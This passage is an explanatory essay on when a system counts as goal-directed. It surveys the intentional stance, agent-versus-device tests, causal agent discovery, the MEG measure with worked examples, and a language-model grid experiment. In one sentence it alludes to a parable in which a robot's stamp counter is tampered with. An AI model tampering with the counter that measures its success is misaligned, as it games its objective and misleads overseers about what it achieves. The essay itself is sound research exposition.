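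Davidson's position also doesn't support the view that choice is inexplicable, since he thought that each mental event is a physical one. The more common complaint, which Jaegwon Kim pressed, is that he conceded too much. If only physical descriptions figure in strict laws, it seems to make no difference to what the woman did that her brain state was a belief about rain. Interventionists have a good answer to Kim, which is that if she had believed something else about the weather, she would have done something else.

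The two sides do conflict when either makes a further claim. Someone who says that she didn't really take the umbrella to stay dry, because her neurons caused the action, has to explain away the table of predictions. If someone claims instead that her beliefs and desires leave nothing to explain, they have to say why the stone stays where it is.

### When a description as an agent earns its place

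The intentional stance is useless if we may call anything an agent, so researchers have tried to define formally when it is worth taking. McGregor and colleagues first ask how many systems can be described in terms of beliefs and goals. A theorist may credit a system with any picture of the world, however wrong, and any goal, provided that the system's behaviour would be the best way to reach that goal if the picture were accurate. Every system has at least one such description. If a system's behaviour involves no randomness, it also has a description that fits no other behaviour, in which the system believes that doing anything else would make success impossible. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proofs.

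McGregor and colleagues regard mechanistic and belief-goal descriptions as two explanations of the same behaviour rather than rival hypotheses. They admit that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which attributions of belief are better than others. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) is stricter and requires the system's internal physical dynamics to be consistent with beliefs about hidden facts and with acting optimally on those beliefs.

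Another approach is to compare how well the two stances predict behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two kinds of model of an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. "Device" models predict the next move from the object's last move and what is in front of it. "Agent" models treat the object as heading for one of the balloons, mostly by a best route. The test starts with even odds on the two kinds of model, then uses Bayes' rule to update those odds on the object's path.

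When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent models as under the device models. The test still classified an object as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. It classified an object that ran in circles as a device. It did the same for one that turned whenever it met a wall, although an observer might have said that the object wanted to avoid walls. An object that moved at random fitted both kinds of model badly, but the test still gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device, because agent and device were the only options.

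In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a test like this considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe looks like a perfect device for stopping water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

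In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice became so bad that the mouse slipped three times out of four, these figures would swap, and a mouse that knew this and wanted cheese would head left. To find out whether it cares about its position for its own sake, an experimenter can make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If it then stops adapting to the ice, position was only a means.

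The umbrella case passes this test, since the woman would leave the umbrella at home if she learned that it leaked. A thermostat fails, since it would not adapt to the wrongly connected air conditioner. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently had they known. They say the same about most networks trained by reward, which adapt only if someone retrains them.

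### Measuring goal-directedness

Both tests sort systems into agents and everything else, although Orseau and colleagues attach a probability. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a matter of degree. Suppose we suspect that a system pursues a utility function *U*. For each average utility that it could achieve, we find the way of behaving that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. Let *M* be the set of all these model behaviours, which covers every level of skill at pursuing *U*. The system's maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, with respect to *U* is then

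max over *m* in *M* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *i*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions. At each one, *d* is the option it takes, *i* is the information it has, *n* is the number of options, and *m*(*d* | *i*) is the probability the model gives to *d*. E is the average over what the system actually does, and the logarithms are natural. So MEG measures how much better the best model predicts the system than random guessing does.

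For example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let *U* be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. Each model in *M* goes towards the cheese with some probability *q*, and the quantity to maximise is

0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*) − log(1/2).

| *q* | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
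| 0.9 | 0.15 |

The maximum is at *q* = 0.8, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. (A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because the measure counts consistent avoidance too.)

A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time and scores zero for goal-directedness towards it. If *U* rewards turning left instead, the same mouse scores 0.69. This is the problem of the trivial utility function again, which MacDermott and colleagues deal with by measuring goal-directedness towards things other than the system's own actions. The score therefore depends heavily on which things a researcher thinks of measuring, and they warn that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right thing.

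They prove that if a system's actions affect X only through Y, its score for Y is at least as high as its score for X, when we allow any utility function over each. In the parable, until somebody tampered with the counter, the robot could change it only by changing the stamps in its inventory. So its behaviour before then could not have given the counter a higher score than the stamps.

### Objections and later work

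Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so wandering at random reaches the black hole as well as any other behaviour. But if all behaviour yields the same utility, the only model in *M* is random guessing, so MEG is zero for every mouse. That seems right for a measure of evidence, since nothing a mouse does here could reveal what it wants.

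Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is more serious, and resembles Okasha's point about the thermostat. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger, and a researcher has to choose one of these descriptions before measuring anything. They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system. That is true, but a measurement can still be wrong even if it depends on what someone chose to measure, as a tailor's does.

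In the more recent *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) look at beliefs as well as behaviour. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An observer who had seen only the runs with the door might have concluded that the model wanted the key only as a means of reaching the goal.

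Failure is also hard to interpret, because a system may have a goal but be bad at reaching it. Arghal and colleagues report that Tom Everitt and others dealt with this in 2025 by first estimating a language model's abilities and then assessing how far it used them. Arghal and colleagues instead trained probes to read their model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The map was coarse, but it roughly preserved the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it.

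A probe can pick up information that a model doesn't use, so agreement is weaker evidence than the experiments in which researchers changed the Sokoban network's plans. But the map gives evidence of a belief that is separate from the move the belief is supposed to explain. If the model heads left when the goal is on the right, a researcher can check whether its map has the goal on the left. If so, "it went left because it thought the goal was there" is a good explanation of the mistake.
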